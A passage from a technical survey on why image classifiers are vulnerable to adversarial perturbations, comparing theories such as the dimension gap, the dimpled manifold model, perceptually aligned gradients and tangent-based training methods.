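| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The preference for normal directions is clear at codimension 1 and absent at codimension 500. Normal directions can also be meaningful here, since the radial direction is normal to both circles and is the only one that leads from one class to the other.

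High codimension allows a classifier to make errors but doesn't force it to. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is correct throughout the tube around the manifold if the training points are dense enough on it. The required spacing doesn't depend on the ambient dimension $D$. The network's behaviour in the directions off the manifold must therefore come from how it learns.

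### The dimension-gap theorem

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, turn the dimension argument into a theorem about trained two-layer ReLU networks. Their data form $k$ clusters, each with one of two labels. The signal has $d$ dimensions and sits inside a $D$-dimensional space, where each cluster also receives its own random shift with variance $\tau^2$ per coordinate. Let $g=D-d$ be the dimension gap and $c$ the fraction of clusters that have the rarer label. After training has converged, perturbations of the following lengths are very likely to be enough to change the prediction:

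$$\text{off the manifold: } O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k\,g\,\tau^2}}\right), \qquad \text{on it: } O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k(2+\tau^2)}}\right).$$

The theorem requires $\tau^2$ to shrink roughly as $1/D$, so if the shifts keep a fixed overall length as dimensions are added, $g\tau^2$ approaches a constant. The off-manifold length then levels off instead of going to zero, and it need not be smaller than the on-manifold length. The largest change to any single coordinate, which is of order $d\sqrt{2\log 2g}/(cg\tau)$, does go to zero, because the same total length is spread over more coordinates. This explains why a perturbation can be too small to see in any single pixel. It doesn't show that the boundary is nearer off the manifold in ordinary distance, and because both expressions are upper bounds, comparing them can't establish which distance is smaller.

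The perturbation in the proof runs along the sum of the clusters' shifts, each given the sign of its cluster's label. New examples from a cluster share its shift, so this "off-manifold" direction helps to predict the label. This differs from the situation in the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, which involve frozen weights. Haldar and colleagues argue that the frozen weights would become irrelevant if training ran to convergence, because the learned weights keep growing and the frozen ones do not.

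In one experiment, grey borders were added to MNIST images, which increased the number of dimensions without adding information. As the borders grew, the perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network first shrank and then levelled off. In another, ResNet-18s were trained to tell dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. Between the smallest and largest images, the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. The networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to changes of a given size per pixel.

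Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels across, a linear SVM kept the same error rate and needed about the same change per pixel to be fooled. Their result may differ because their SVM was regularized, which discourages it from using the additional directions. Haldar and colleagues note in their later paper on slow learning that removing redundant dimensions with methods such as PCA does not make networks more robust in practice, which is also evidence against the gap being the only cause.

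### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training moves the decision boundary in two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the whole image manifold and runs roughly parallel to it. In the second, it bends slightly up or down around the training points, forming shallow dimples that put each point on the correct side.

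The toy function from the first section, $f(a,b)=3a^2-2a^3+cb$, shows why shallow dimples go with steep normal slopes. Its training points are $(0,0)$ with label 0 and $(1,0)$ with label 1, and the boundary is where $f=\tfrac12$. The boundary is 0.5 away from either point along the manifold, but only $0.5/c$ away perpendicular to the manifold, or 0.05 if $c=10$. It passes just above the first point, crosses the manifold halfway between the two, and passes just below the second. Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours this arrangement because a large normal slope lets the network fit neighbouring points of different classes with only gentle bends.

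The model predicts that perturbations are tiny, because the boundary is just above or below every image, and that they look like noise rather than the target class, because they are perpendicular to the direction of that class's images. Both phases are visible in two- and three-dimensional examples with a two-layer network. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. That fits the model, but a small average distance doesn't show that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

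For more direct evidence, Shamir and colleagues estimated tangent spaces with autoencoders and measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay within them. They also searched for adversarial examples using only steps within the tangent space. The table gives their results, with length ratios converted to approximate shares of squared length.

| Data set | Tangent share of perturbation | Share in a random direction | Distance when confined to tangent steps, relative to unrestricted |
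|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.7 times |

Off-manifold perturbations only had to be 1 to 3% longer than unrestricted ones. The boundary is several times further away along the manifold, but on MNIST and ImageNet the large number of normal directions is enough to explain this. By the $1/\sqrt s$ rule, a gradient that pointed in a random direction would give 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 in the last column. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the perturbations avoid the tangent space more than chance would predict.

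How the perturbations look is better evidence that splitting them into tangent and normal parts is meaningful. On MNIST, one perturbation turned an 8 into a 2, and its small tangent part darkened the strokes that close the loops. On CIFAR-10, tangent perturbations coloured a plane like a bird and shortened its wings. The normal parts looked like faint noise around the object.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

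Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied adversarial examples on and off the manifold separately. They built a data set of letters in 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and other transformations, so that they knew the manifold exactly. When they projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto the manifold, they nearly always recovered the original image, which means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. But the transformations have only a handful of coordinates, compared with 784 pixels in each image, so random noise would also be nearly perpendicular.

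In one study, researchers looked for errors on the manifold by changing an image's underlying coordinates instead of its pixels. For images of handwriting and clothing, they used a generative model for each class. The changes that led to mistakes were recognizable, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. The researchers counted such an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original label was still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Otherwise, the image has changed class and the network may be right.

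Stutz and colleagues regard an on-manifold adversarial example as an ordinary generalization error, because it could have appeared in the test set. They report that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization, and that training on such examples improves test accuracy. Increasing the training set from 250 to 40,000 images improved generalization but did not affect robustness to ordinary adversarial examples. This result is some evidence against the idea that overfitting tilts the decision boundaries of deep networks, since more data should then have reduced the tilt. It fits the frozen-weights explanation well, because extra images from the same manifold leave those weights frozen.

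### Perturbations that predict labels

The main challenge to this account is a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which Shamir and colleagues describe using two classes, cats and guacamole. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to tell the classes apart, then used it to perturb each training image slightly so that the network predicted the other class. They then trained a second network from scratch on only the perturbed images, labelled with the first network's new predictions. Every image that looked like a cat was therefore labelled guacamole, and vice versa. The second network still had good accuracy on ordinary test images with their original labels.

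Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label of real images. The second network learned these patterns from the perturbations and detected them in the unaltered test images.

If the perturbations were purely normal to the manifold, this should not have worked. Suppose that a cat has the value $+1$ along the manifold and guacamole $-1$, and that a perturbation changes only the height off the manifold, from 0 to $-\delta$ for cats and $+\delta$ for guacamole. In the second training set, cat-like content and negative height both go with the label guacamole. A linear classifier that starts at zero learns both associations. The test images all have height 0, so only their content affects the output, and the classifier gets every one wrong.

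Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric argument. In their picture, the first network's boundary passes a distance $\varepsilon$ below the cats and $\varepsilon$ above the guacamole. The perturbations warp the manifold by moving cats down by $2\varepsilon$ and guacamole up by $2\varepsilon$. The second network's boundary first follows this warped manifold, then bends back by $\varepsilon$ to fit the new labels. It ends up $\varepsilon$ below the cats' original position and $\varepsilon$ above the guacamole's, almost exactly where the first boundary was, so the second network classifies real images correctly.

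The geometry is consistent, but it depends on the boundary closely following the warped manifold. A flat boundary at height zero would separate the second training set perfectly but be useless on the test images. In the linear example, training moves the boundary in the wrong direction, because each cat image labelled guacamole lowers the cat score of everything that looks like a cat. Shamir and colleagues support the reply with a schematic drawing, not measurements of the second network's boundary. They say their explanation does not necessarily contradict Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, and they associate non-robust features with off-manifold dimensions.

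That association works only with a loose definition of "off-manifold". A direction in which real images never vary cannot help predict their labels, but a direction in which they vary slightly can, as can fine texture that an autoencoder leaves out of its estimated tangent space. The cluster shifts in the dimension-gap theorem are an example. Perturbations could therefore be measured as almost entirely normal to the manifold and still contain the features that the second network learned. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two accounts, although it means giving up the claim that the perturbations are meaningless.

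### Boundaries in directions that don't help to classify

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that decision boundaries lie far from the data in directions that do not help to classify it. This appears to contradict a large gradient normal to the data manifold, since normal directions do not help to classify the data either.

Distinguishing a single direction from many resolves part of the conflict. In the two-layer example of the previous section, the boundary was 7.5 away along the combined normal gradient, but it is about 224 away along a typical one of the 900 normal directions and about 56 away within a group of 16 such directions. A network's boundary can therefore be far away within every small group of unhelpful directions but close when all of them are combined.

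A direction can be unhelpful for classification either because images vary along it without any relation to their labels or because they don't vary along it at all. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that in the first case, training flattens the network's response and the boundary moves away. This finding would conflict with the frozen-weight explanation only if the boundary were also far away along the combined gradient in directions without any variance.

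### Tests that would separate the accounts

Repeating the relabelling experiment on data with a known manifold would be the most informative test. One could generate images that lie exactly in a linear subspace, split each perturbation into its tangent and normal parts, and train a new network on each part. If the perturbations work by carrying predictive features, only the network trained on the tangent parts should do well on real images, because the normal parts can't contain such features. The dimpled manifold reply implies that the network trained on the normal parts should do well.

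Adversarial perturbations also often fool networks other than the one they were made for. Shared predictive features would easily explain this transfer, since different networks trained on the same task can learn the same features, but frozen random weights would not, because they differ between networks. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main problem their model leaves open, and suggest that the common shape of the image manifold may help explain it. Measuring whether the tangent or the normal part of a perturbation transfers between networks with different starting weights would show how much of the effect random initialization can account for.

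## Why robust networks have input gradients that follow the data

Suppose someone repeatedly changes a photograph's pixels in the direction that most increases the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary convolutional network, this usually gives a grainier version of the same photograph, while with an adversarially trained network, an object of the chosen class gradually appears. Tsipras and colleagues noticed the same contrast in single input gradients, which look like noise in standard models but resemble the object in robust ones. Researchers call gradients that resemble the object perceptually aligned gradients.

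Input gradients that follow the data can also arise without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) also reports them in networks that are not highly robust. These networks were trained against very small perturbations and are about as accurate as standard networks.

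In Srinivas and Bordt's account, robust training makes a network less sensitive off the manifold than along it, which is the reverse of the direction claim. The remaining gradient therefore points along the manifold, towards other plausible images.

### Two definitions that coincide for small noise

Take one output $f$ at a data point $x$, and let $u$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per entry. Srinivas and Bordt define relative off-manifold robustness as a bound on the share of the response that comes from the normal part of the noise:

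$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+P_Nu)-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\;\le\;\rho_1 .$$

They define on-manifold gradient alignment as a bound on the normal share of the squared gradient:

$$\frac{\|P_N\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\;\le\;\rho_2 .$$

For small noise, Novak and colleagues' calculation gives $\sigma^2\|P_N\nabla f\|^2$ for the numerator of the first ratio and $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ for the denominator, so the two ratios are equal. With larger noise, whether they are equal depends on the manifold's curvature, because a long normal step from a curved manifold can land on another part of it.

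The theorem is therefore close to a restatement. It usefully turns a question about what gradients look like into one about which noise a network responds to, but it doesn't explain why training would specifically suppress the response to noise normal to the data manifold.

### Why an even penalty has uneven effects

None of the usual methods for robust training distinguishes tangent from normal directions. Gradient-norm regularization adds $\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2$ to the loss, which penalizes all directions equally. Adversarial training with small perturbations approximately penalizes the length of the gradient of the loss $\ell$, because the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ is parallel to that gradient and raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|$.

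The unevenness comes from the rest of the objective. Srinivas and Bordt split the penalty into its two parts:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\|P_T\nabla f\|^2+\lambda\|P_N\nabla f\|^2 .$$

A classifier's output must change along the data manifold to distinguish the classes, so reducing the part of the input gradient tangent to the manifold eventually raises the loss on the data. Reducing the part normal to the manifold doesn't, because no data lie in those directions.

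A linear model shows how strong the effect is. Its gradient is its weight vector, so the penalty becomes weight decay. For the squared loss from the section on gradient descent, with penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, the best weight along a principal component with variance $s_j^2$ is

$$w_j=\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}\,w_j^* ,$$

where $w_j^*$ is the best weight without a penalty. With $\lambda=0.01$, a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight, a direction of variance 0.0001 keeps 1%, and a direction without variance keeps nothing.

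According to the formula, a direction with little variance loses nearly all of its weight, even if it helps to predict the label. Robust training would therefore remove both leftover initial weights and the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Losing these patterns may be one reason why robust training lowers accuracy.

In a nonlinear network on a curved manifold, the tangent and normal parts of the penalty depend on each other. On a circle, the horizontal direction is tangent at the top and normal at the side, so the weights that create a normal slope at one point may also create a tangent slope that is needed at another. Srinivas and Bordt assume that the model can adjust these parts separately, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

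### The data manifold and the signal manifold

Some tangent directions are unrelated to the label. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, changing the grass gives another natural photograph but shouldn't affect whether the classifier recognizes a dog. Srinivas and Bordt therefore use a mask to split each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the class. They choose the mask that achieves this with the fewest pixels in the signal. The signal manifold consists of the masked images, and they hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie along it.

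Their argument concerns the Bayes optimal classifier, which computes class probabilities from the true distribution of the data. Its gradient for class $i$ is

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

Since these densities are zero or undefined off the manifold, Srinivas and Bordt replace them with slightly noisy versions. They assume that every gradient on the right-hand side is tangent to the data manifold, which makes the combination tangent too. They argue that every class contributes the same vector in the distractor pixels. The class probabilities sum to one, so these contributions cancel and only the signal pixels have a non-zero gradient.

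Both steps need stronger assumptions than the definitions provide. The distractor cancels only if it is independent of the signal within each class as well as independent of the label. Suppose a classifier must tell white cats from grey ones in varying light. The wall behind the cat doesn't depend on the cat's colour, so it is a distractor by definition, but its brightness shows how strong the light is. The best classifier compares the cat with the wall, so its gradient is nonzero on both.

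The tangency assumption fails when the classes lie on separate manifolds. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's problem of two concentric circles, the best classifier's gradient is normal to both circles. If the classes of photographs also lie on disconnected pieces, as *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* suggests, the best possible gradient may have a substantial normal component.

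The split into signal and distractor can also be trivial. According to Srinivas and Bordt, ordinary MNIST has no distractor, because the whole digit is informative and the background is zero. In a data set with many diverse classes, the background may also help predict the class.

One experiment tested this distinction by adding noise to images with a known distractor, the letter "A" placed above or below an MNIST digit. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This supports the hypothesis that robust training concentrates sensitivity on the signal, although a single fixed letter is an unusually easy distractor.

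### How the response changes as training becomes more robust

Srinivas and Bordt found that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers respond more to noise normal to the data manifold than to noise tangent to it. In the same experiment, they also tested ResNet-18s trained with gradient-norm regularization, randomized smoothing or adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. All three methods produced the same sequence of results across those strengths.

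| Regime | Response off the manifold | Response along the manifold | Accuracy | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than along it, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along it | Roughly constant | High | Resemble the object |
| Excessive robustness | Still falling | Falling | Falls steeply | Lose the resemblance |

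Srinivas and Bordt compared each input gradient with the score that a diffusion model estimated for the same image. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which uses the activations of another network. Similarity rose as robust training became stronger, peaked at moderate strength, and then declined. The same happened on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier, which nobody can compute for photographs.

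The order of events supports the penalty argument, which predicts that the normal response falls first, with little loss of accuracy, and that accuracy drops once the tangent response falls. However, the constant tangent response in the first two regimes is hard to interpret because the measurements use probabilities. Robust training tends to make a network less confident, which increases the response of the probabilities through the factor $p(1-p)$, while flatter logits reduce it. These two effects may partly cancel.

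The point where the response to normal noise drops below the response to tangent noise also means less than it seems to. If the perturbations have equal length, the two responses match when only 4% of the squared gradient is tangent. For 90% to be tangent, the response to tangent noise would have to be about 14 times the response to normal noise. Srinivas and Bordt report a fixed length, but they don't mention rescaling the noise after projecting it. Without rescaling, the responses would match when 50% of the squared gradient is tangent.

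On Bordt and colleagues' generated digits, adversarial training raised the tangent part of the gradient from 0.31 to 0.68 of the gradient's length, or from about 10% to 46% of its squared length. After training, a typical tangent direction accounts for about 87 times as much of the squared length as a typical normal direction, up from 11 times, but the normal directions together still account for more than half. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which uses robust networks to find realistic changes to an image, describes the gradients of off-manifold robust classifiers as forced to lie approximately in the tangent space, a stronger claim than these results support.

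*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network recognizes as a given class. The alignment is at chance for standard networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones. This low alignment is compatible with gradients that follow the data, though it may seem to be evidence against that account. If a network barely responds to changes normal to the data manifold, it will give the same label to inputs that differ greatly in those directions, so the set of recognized inputs should extend far in them.

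### Training for aligned gradients also makes networks robust

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $g_c(x)$ is a target direction for class $c$. The cosine depends only on the direction of the gradient, so the method doesn't directly penalize its length.

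The experiments used four target gradients. Three point from the image $x$ to a representative $r_c$ of class $c$, which is an arbitrary image from the class, the average image of the class, or the nearest image in a limited set from the class. The fourth is an estimate of the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x)$ from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, this gradient is the score for images of class $c$ minus the score for all images, and the diffusion model estimates both scores at a moderate noise level.

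The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images before and after AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks, with perturbations of length up to 0.5.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Vision transformer, clean | Vision transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 78.1% | 15.5% |
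| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 79.0% | 13.7% |
| Target: nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 79.0% | 13.9% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial, same type of perturbation | 86.8% | 60.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the networks more robust. Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a form of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the same attack from 57.4% to 62.7%. This fits the geometric account, because if a network needs a certain tangent slope to classify the images, forcing its gradient to point in a direction with a small normal component limits the normal slope.

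The cruder targets also allow another explanation for the robustness. The vector $r_c-x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_c\|^2$, so with one fixed representative per class, the extra term pushes the network towards choosing the class with the closest representative. This rule changes slowly with the input, and its gradient doesn't have to be tangent to the data manifold. Some of the robustness may therefore come from learning a smoother function, whether or not its gradients follow the manifold. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

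The diffusion target provides information about the image distribution that ordinary labels don't contain. This could explain why it also improved the vision transformer's accuracy on clean images. Ganz and colleagues attribute that gain to regularization, which a flexible network needs when trained on a small data set.

### Changing a gradient without changing the predictions

People often use input gradients to explain a prediction, for example by highlighting the pixels where the gradient is largest. If the data don't determine the part of the gradient normal to the data manifold, much of the explanation may be arbitrary.

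*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants mainly by gender, giving it a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds the tax paid as a third input. Tax is always 40% of income, so $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax, so the gradient makes the score appear to depend almost entirely on income and tax.

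The paper proves more generally that, for any classifier on a $d$-dimensional manifold in $D$ dimensions, the gradient's component normal to the manifold can be changed to any chosen value without changing the classifier's outputs on the manifold. After suitable rescaling, the mean squared difference between the new gradient and an arbitrary target is at most $d/D$.

In the paper's experiments, a second network was trained to reproduce the first one's outputs and to have gradients that match a picture of the number 42. On image data sets including CIFAR-10, the new networks' gradients closely resembled the 42, even on test images. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the mean squared difference between the two networks' class probabilities was around 0.001.

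Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space removes most of the manipulation, because two functions that agree on the manifold have the same slope along it. Testing the model off the manifold can also reveal the manipulation. For example, a one-unit error in an applicant's reported tax would change the bank's score by 1,000. A robust model can't have such a steep slope normal to the manifold, which is a practical reason to trust its gradients more.

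Logit gradients have another weakness that neither safeguard fixes. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. A simple way to change the logit gradients is to add the same function $h(x)$ to every logit. This changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla h$, including the part tangent to the manifold, but leaves the softmax probabilities the same at every input, on or off the manifold. Adversarial training doesn't prevent this, because the loss and the attack on it depend only on the probabilities. The gradient of a log probability, or of the difference between two logits, avoids the problem because $h$ cancels.

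### Whether tangent explanations are better explanations

Bordt and colleagues asked people to compare explanations without telling them how the explanations were made. On MNIST, participants chose the tangent part of an explanation as more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the normal part. On CIFAR-10, they judged whether the raw gradient or the gradient multiplied by the image better highlighted the object. The multiplied gradient had a larger tangent fraction (0.43 versus 0.27), and participants chose it in 217 comparisons and the raw gradient in 36. But multiplying by the image also copies some of the image into the explanation, which could make the object easier to see regardless of what the network had learned.

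A random vector tangent to the data manifold looks structured but has no connection to the model, so Bordt and colleagues treat tangency as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Whether it is even necessary depends on what the explanation is for. If a network responds to faint noise normal to the manifold, an explanation that omits this response will look better but hide why an adversarial perturbation works.

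Another way to judge an explanation is to check whether it highlights the part of the input that determines the label. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) applies this test to images that combine an informative part with an irrelevant one. Srinivas and Bordt summarize the result as showing that the gradients of robust models highlight the informative regions but not the distractors. The paper also analyses a simplified network in which every input gradient is a multiple of one fixed vector, so the gradient can't show where the informative part of a particular image is, even if the network classifies that image correctly.

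### Vision transformers and vision-language models

In a vision transformer, attention changes the computation according to the input, which adds another source of noise to the gradient. If we write the network as $f(x)=A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ is the transformation that it applies to the image $x$, the change in the output for a small step $\Delta$ is

$$A(x)\,\Delta+\big(DA(x)[\Delta]\big)\,x ,$$

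where $DA(x)[\Delta]$ is the resulting change in the transformation. *DAVE* (2026) separates these terms, discards the second and averages the first over a distribution of inputs, which suppresses high-frequency fluctuations. This may show more clearly which parts of the image the network uses. However, the discarded term is part of the network's sensitivity, so a clean map from this method is not evidence that the network has an aligned input gradient.

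The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studied 38 image classifiers and vision-language models. The method measures how well the edges in an image overlap with the edges in the gradient of the loss with respect to that image. With ten unlabelled images unrelated to the models' task, ranking models by this overlap put 84% of pairs in the same order as adversarial attacks did, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 73% for large vision-language models, but there were only five of them.

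Edges are a plausible place to find tangent sensitivity. Moving an object slightly changes the pixels mainly at its edges, so the tangent direction for that movement is concentrated there. But normal noise can also be concentrated at edges, so sensitivity there could be tangent or normal. Wang and colleagues describe a general theoretical link between their measure and robustness as an open problem. The experiments on ResNet-18 separated tangent from normal sensitivity, but there appears to be no such measurement for robust vision transformers.

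## Training methods that set sensitivity direction by direction

Adversarial training and gradient penalties act equally on every direction, so the rest of the loss determines where the network remains sensitive. Other methods target specific directions, and many of these make a classifier less sensitive along the data manifold, which seems to be the opposite of what robust training achieves.

### Tangent propagation

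In the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, started from something that anyone building a digit classifier knows in advance: a slightly rotated 3 is still a 3. Let $s(\alpha,x)$ be the image $x$ rotated by an angle $\alpha$, with $s(0,x)=x$. The tangent vector for rotation is $t(x)=\partial s(\alpha,x)/\partial\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$. If the output $G(x)$ should not change under a small rotation, its derivative along $t$ should be zero. Their method, tangent propagation, adds the square of that derivative to the loss:

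$$\sum_x\Big[\ell(G(x),y)+\mu\sum_i\|J(x)\,t_i(x)\|^2\Big],$$

where $i$ runs over the chosen transformations and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute $t$ for rotation, they rotate the image by a tiny angle, smooth it slightly, take the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original and divide by the angle.

A sideways shift is easier to work out by hand. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a blurred vertical stroke in which each row of pixels has the values $(0,\,0.5,\,1,\,0.5,\,0)$. As the stroke moves right, each pixel changes at about half the difference between its left and right neighbours, so the tangent vector in each row is $(-0.25,\,-0.5,\,0,\,0.5,\,0.25)$. If the gradient of the score for "1" in each row is $(0,\,0.2,\,1,\,0.6,\,0)$, the dot product of the two vectors is 0.2 per row, or 2 over a stroke ten rows tall, so the penalty is $4\mu$. If training changes the gradient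 to $(0,\,0.4,\,1,\,0.4,\,0)$, the penalty falls to zero. The response to a darker stroke stays at 1.4 per row, whereas a penalty on the whole gradient would have weakened it.

Each tangent vector adds an extra forward and backward pass during training. A few vectors cover many transformations, because a network that is locally invariant to horizontal and vertical shifts is also locally invariant to diagonal ones. Six cover every small linear change of an image's coordinates. The invariance has to stay local because a 6 that rotates far enough becomes a 9, as Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) point out in *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition*.

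### Training on transformed copies

The obvious alternative is to train on the rotated images themselves, and for small rotations this is nearly the same thing. Let $\alpha$ be random with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and take a single output with squared loss. To second order,

$$\mathbb{E}\big(G(s(\alpha,x))-y\big)^2\approx(G(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\big(J(x)t(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2\,(G(x)-y)\,\kappa,$$

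where $\kappa$ is the second derivative of $G(s(\alpha,x))$ with respect to $\alpha$ at zero. Once the network fits the label, the last term disappears, and what remains is tangent propagation with $\mu=\sigma^2$.

For larger transformations, training on rotated copies differs from penalizing the derivative along the tangent vector, because the copies follow the curved manifold and the tangent vector leaves it. The penalty also allows the output to be flat at the image but change a short distance away, which training on the copies would prevent.

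Simard and colleagues preferred the penalty to training on distorted copies, because the copies are so similar to the originals that gradient descent learns slowly from them. Their evidence was a toy function of one variable with three plateaus. A small network learned it in 1,300 passes through the data with the penalty and 8,000 with extra training points. They also reported that the penalty did better than ordinary training on digits, but they used only 480 images in total. In 1998, Simard and colleagues wrote that there had still been few experiments with the method.

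### Tangents learned from data

Nobody can list the transformations that turn one photograph of a dog into another. The contractive autoencoder of Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, offers a way to learn the tangents. It adds the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the reconstruction error:

$$\sum_x\Big[\|x-g(h(x))\|^2+\lambda\Big\|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\Big\|_F^2\Big],$$

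where $h$ is the encoder and $g$ the decoder. The penalty shrinks the encoder's response in every direction, but the decoder cannot tell neighbouring images apart unless the encoder responds to the differences between them. The directions in which the encoder stays sensitive should therefore be mostly tangent.

Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues turned this into a training method in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, also from 2011. They trained a stack of contractive autoencoders without labels, took the singular value decomposition of the encoder's Jacobian at each training image, and kept the leading singular vectors as tangents. They then added an output layer and trained the whole network on labels with the tangent propagation penalty along those vectors. The table gives the error on MNIST test images.

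| Training | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 25.81% | 10.7% | 1.60% |
| Contractive pretraining | 13.47% | 4.77% | 1.04% |
| Contractive pretraining and tangent penalty | 12.03% | 3.64% | 0.81% |

The tangent penalty helped every time, but most of the improvement over an ordinary network came from the pretraining. There is less evidence from datasets other than digits. On CIFAR-10, Rifai and colleagues used the learned tangents to define a distance that ignores movement along them, which raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy only from 25.4% to 26.5%.

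Later methods took the tangents from the decoder of a generative model, as *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* does.

### Manifold regularization

The manifold regularization of Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, published in 2006, avoids estimating tangents. It links every data point, labelled or not, to its near neighbours, with a weight $w_{ij}$ that is larger for closer pairs, and penalizes differences in output across the links:

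$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2=\mathbf f^\top L\,\mathbf f .$$

Here $\mathbf f$ lists the outputs $f_i$ at all the points. The graph Laplacian $L$ has each point's total link weight on the diagonal and $-w_{ij}$ elsewhere. The step between two close neighbours is nearly tangent to the manifold, so the penalty approximates the squared slope along it. The penalty does not measure the slope in normal directions, so the method uses a separate smoothness penalty over the whole input space for those.

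For example, four points might lie in a row, with labels 0 and 1 at the ends and two unlabelled points between them. If the middle link has weight 0.1 because it spans a gap, and the other two links have weight 1, the outputs that minimize the penalty are 0, 0.08, 0.92 and 1. Five sixths of the change happens across the gap, so the unlabelled points have moved the steep part of the function to where data are sparse.

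Penalizing differences in output between points linked in a graph helps only if points that are close along the manifold tend to share a label and the graph's links follow the manifold. Pixel distances are a poor guide to either. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, examined 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that, for most of them, the nearest image of another class was about as close as the nearest image of the same class, or closer. A graph built from pixel distances would link many images of cats to images of dogs and lorries, and the penalty would push the network's outputs for them together. Penalizing the slope of the output along the coordinates of a generative model doesn't require a graph, but it depends on the quality of the model.

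### Separate penalties for tangent and normal directions

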